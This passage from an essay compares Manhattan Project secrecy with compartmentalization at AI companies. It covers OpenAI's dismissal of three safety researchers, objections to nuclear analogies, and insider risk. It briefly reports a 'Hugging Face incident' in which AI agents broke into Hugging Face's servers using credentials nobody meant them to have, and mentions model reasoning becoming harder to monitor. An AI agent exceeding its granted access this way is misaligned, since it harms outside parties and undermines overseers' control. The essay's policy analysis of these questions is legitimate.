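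On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an internal investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but did not specify what the researchers had disclosed.

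The researchers gave their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and in posts online. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although he had been the technical contact for METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three denied being the source of a press leak. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

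The two sides disagree about the motive but may disagree less about what happened, because OpenAI relies on its written policies while the researchers rely on "the working norms of the time." People can widely ignore a rule that is clear on paper, as they did at Los Alamos with the rule about locking up documents. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct could suddenly become grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is."

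An outsider cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the three shared and with whom. Dismissal might be reasonable if they gave away something that could help a thief, but if they gave METR facts it needed to understand the break-in, OpenAI punished them for making the investigation work. The Army's wartime dismissals raised a similar problem, since anyone who could not see the files could not tell strong cases from weak ones.

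A written list of people, subjects and channels, like the one Chicago and Los Alamos used from 1943, would be a partial remedy. OpenAI had named Korbak as a contact, but the researchers' complaint about unclear rules suggests that he had no equally clear list of subjects. A written agreement with METR could have prevented the argument, or at least made it clear who had broken the terms. It would need to be more generous than the wartime one and let investigators request unlisted information, because a company cannot predict everything that will matter.

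### Open discussion without a fence

Groves tolerated the colloquium at Los Alamos partly because the laboratory was isolated. AI companies cannot rely on isolation in return for allowing open discussion, because their researchers live among other people, keep their phones and change employers. For example, Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems behave as intended.

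The bomb's scientists also had a common enemy, which made secrecy easier to accept. In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita finds the same reasoning among AI developers today. He quotes Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who argued in a 1940 memorandum that if Germany might have a bomb, the best reply was the threat of a similar one. Many AI developers likewise say that if they stop, someone worse will continue.

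An AI company's closest rivals may be in the same city. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that the United States and China are in a race, although the White House named its AI plan "Winning the Race." An employee who agrees with them has less reason to keep a secret for the country's sake, and may suspect that the secret mostly serves the company.

Open discussion has benefits even without a secured site or a wartime enemy. At Los Alamos it helped most among the people still inventing the implosion bomb, and AI researchers do similar work. This is a reason to keep information within the group working on a problem but let everyone in that group discuss the whole problem, instead of confining each person to a task. It is also a reason to include safety staff in the group from the beginning.

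Oppenheimer's loose test in 1943 for sharing a document was whether it would help the recipient do the work or keep its secrets. An AI company could also use this test to decide whom to admit to a secret project, without moving to an isolated site like Los Alamos, provided that scientists who understood the requests made the decisions.

### Who has to hear about a hazard

Y-12's chemists did not know about a hazard that physicists at Los Alamos understood well. An AI company creates the same situation when it excludes the people who understand a model's risks from the project to train it.

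The problem may be harder in AI, because nobody has a theory of model behavior comparable to the one the physicists could use to calculate safe limits. Korbak, for example, worked on why the reasoning of a group of OpenAI models called Astra had become harder to monitor. To answer such a question, a researcher usually has to examine the model and how its makers trained it, and nobody can list in advance which facts will matter.

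Oak Ridge and Los Alamos also answered to one authority, and Oppenheimer could insist that the plant listen to Feynman. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI brought it in, and a company that invites an evaluator can limit what the evaluator sees. Hugging Face, whose servers the agents broke into, was outside OpenAI's compartments. The lesson from Oak Ridge applies more strongly to AI companies than it did to the Army because the people who most need a warning about an AI system may work for another company, with no clearance and no shared superior to appeal to.

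A company does not have to explain everything. An organization can replace its old cryptography without knowing how the attack on it works, because experts have already worked out what the organization should do. K-25 similarly relied on built-in limits. People need the reasons when no one has yet found a safe procedure, or when they will have to recognize a danger the procedure does not cover.

### Insiders

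Need-to-know rules could not stop Fuchs and Hall from giving away their own work, and they could not stop a researcher on an AI company's most secret project from doing the same. Limiting access to fewer people leaves a foreign intelligence service fewer people to recruit, but it doesn't show the company which of them to trust.

An AI company also has weaker means of watching its staff than the Army had. It cannot censor their mail or have a suspect drafted, and even with those powers Groves's force caught none of the spies at Los Alamos. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* is right that matching this record would not be good enough, but the failure is a poor argument for more compartments. A company would probably gain more by ensuring that no single employee can copy a model's weights.

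AI agents can work inside a company's systems, which makes them a kind of insider that Groves never had to consider. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in used credentials that nobody had meant them to have. Need-to-know rules suit agents better than scientists in one respect, because agents have no morale to damage or careers to interrupt. But an agent doing open-ended research may need broad access for the same reason that Fuchs did.

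Manhattan Project employees could also expect the restrictions to end with the war, whereas AI development has no expected end date. Each year more people leave a company knowing its ideas, and staff who would tolerate a rule for two years may leave if it lasts ten.

Some secrets expire. The details of the cryptographic weaknesses will matter much less once everyone has replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, but others will take longer. When a company imposes this kind of restriction, it could also set a date to review it. That would be harder for a training method the company wants to keep from competitors indefinitely.

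### What a delay would cost

Compartmentalization wasted work, but this often did not delay the first bombs, because they had to wait for uranium and plutonium. AI companies also face a physical bottleneck, the specialized chips that train their models. If a company's next model has to wait for a new data center, a researcher who spends a month waiting for access to a restricted project may not delay the model.

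The comparison fails when an idea can relieve the bottleneck. A better training method can produce the same result with fewer chips, so keeping it from another team may delay that team's work even while chips are scarce. The nearest wartime case was thermal diffusion, whose late start delayed the bomb by at most about two months. A training method that doubled the value of every chip would matter far more. An AI company therefore can't use the wartime estimates to calculate how much its own compartmentalization delays its work, and those estimates probably understate the delay.

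Some employees may also welcome a delay. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 people at OpenAI signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, a name that suggests they wanted more control over the speed of development. Compartmentalization would be a poor way to get that control, because it slows safety research along with everything else and leaves employees less able to judge how fast the work is going. People preparing for a powerful model would have the same trouble planning that Los Alamos had without the production schedules.

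### Objections to the analogy

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a commission that advises Congress on China, which in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the current competition "Manhattan Project 2."

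She points out that a nuclear weapon does its harm directly, on a leader's order, while an AI model does much of its harm after a company releases it and people misuse it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. This limits what a company can learn from the effort to hide the bomb's purpose and date, since a company eventually has to show customers what its product does. The difference matters less before release, when only the company's own staff may know what a model can do.

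Gibbons accepts the comparison in one respect, as a warning against giving one person enormous responsibility. Her examples are the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and AI executives' power to release a model. Groves is another example, from the war, because few people knew enough to question him. Employees at an AI lab who see only their own project are similarly badly placed to check its chief executive.

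The historian Adam Tooze argued in a *Financial Times* column in October that AI is not a repeat of the Manhattan Project, and he quotes the central passage in *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026). The difference, he writes, is "political economy." He describes a present world of enormous private fortunes, risky debt and financial engineering, not one of "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls."

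In a column that the Dubai newspaper *Al Bayan* translated as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), Tooze (2026) describes the wartime project as a model of state-run industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned about existential risks, people immediately suspected them of seeking regulations that would protect their businesses. Tooze also thinks the comparison understates the danger, because the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilization. The South China Morning Post argues that although private contractors such as DuPont worked on the bomb, the project belonged to the federal government, which in AI has become "a mere tenant."

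These objections are convincing arguments against copying the project. Groves had a wartime government behind him and could overrule a contractor or another laboratory. An AI lab executive has no such power over competitors, and has investors who would lose money if the work stopped. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

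Narrower comparisons can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, finds that critics often reject proposals based on nuclear history because the technologies differ, but argues that this history can inform policy despite those differences. Y-12's chemists lacked information and Fuchs had access to implosion work because of how the project divided up knowledge, and government ownership had little to do with either.

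The British found that the Americans could use security as an excuse, and private ownership makes this problem worse. An AI company has a commercial reason to hide almost everything it does, including things it also has good safety reasons to hide. Its employees and the public cannot tell which reason is behind a particular restriction unless someone independent of the company is allowed to check.
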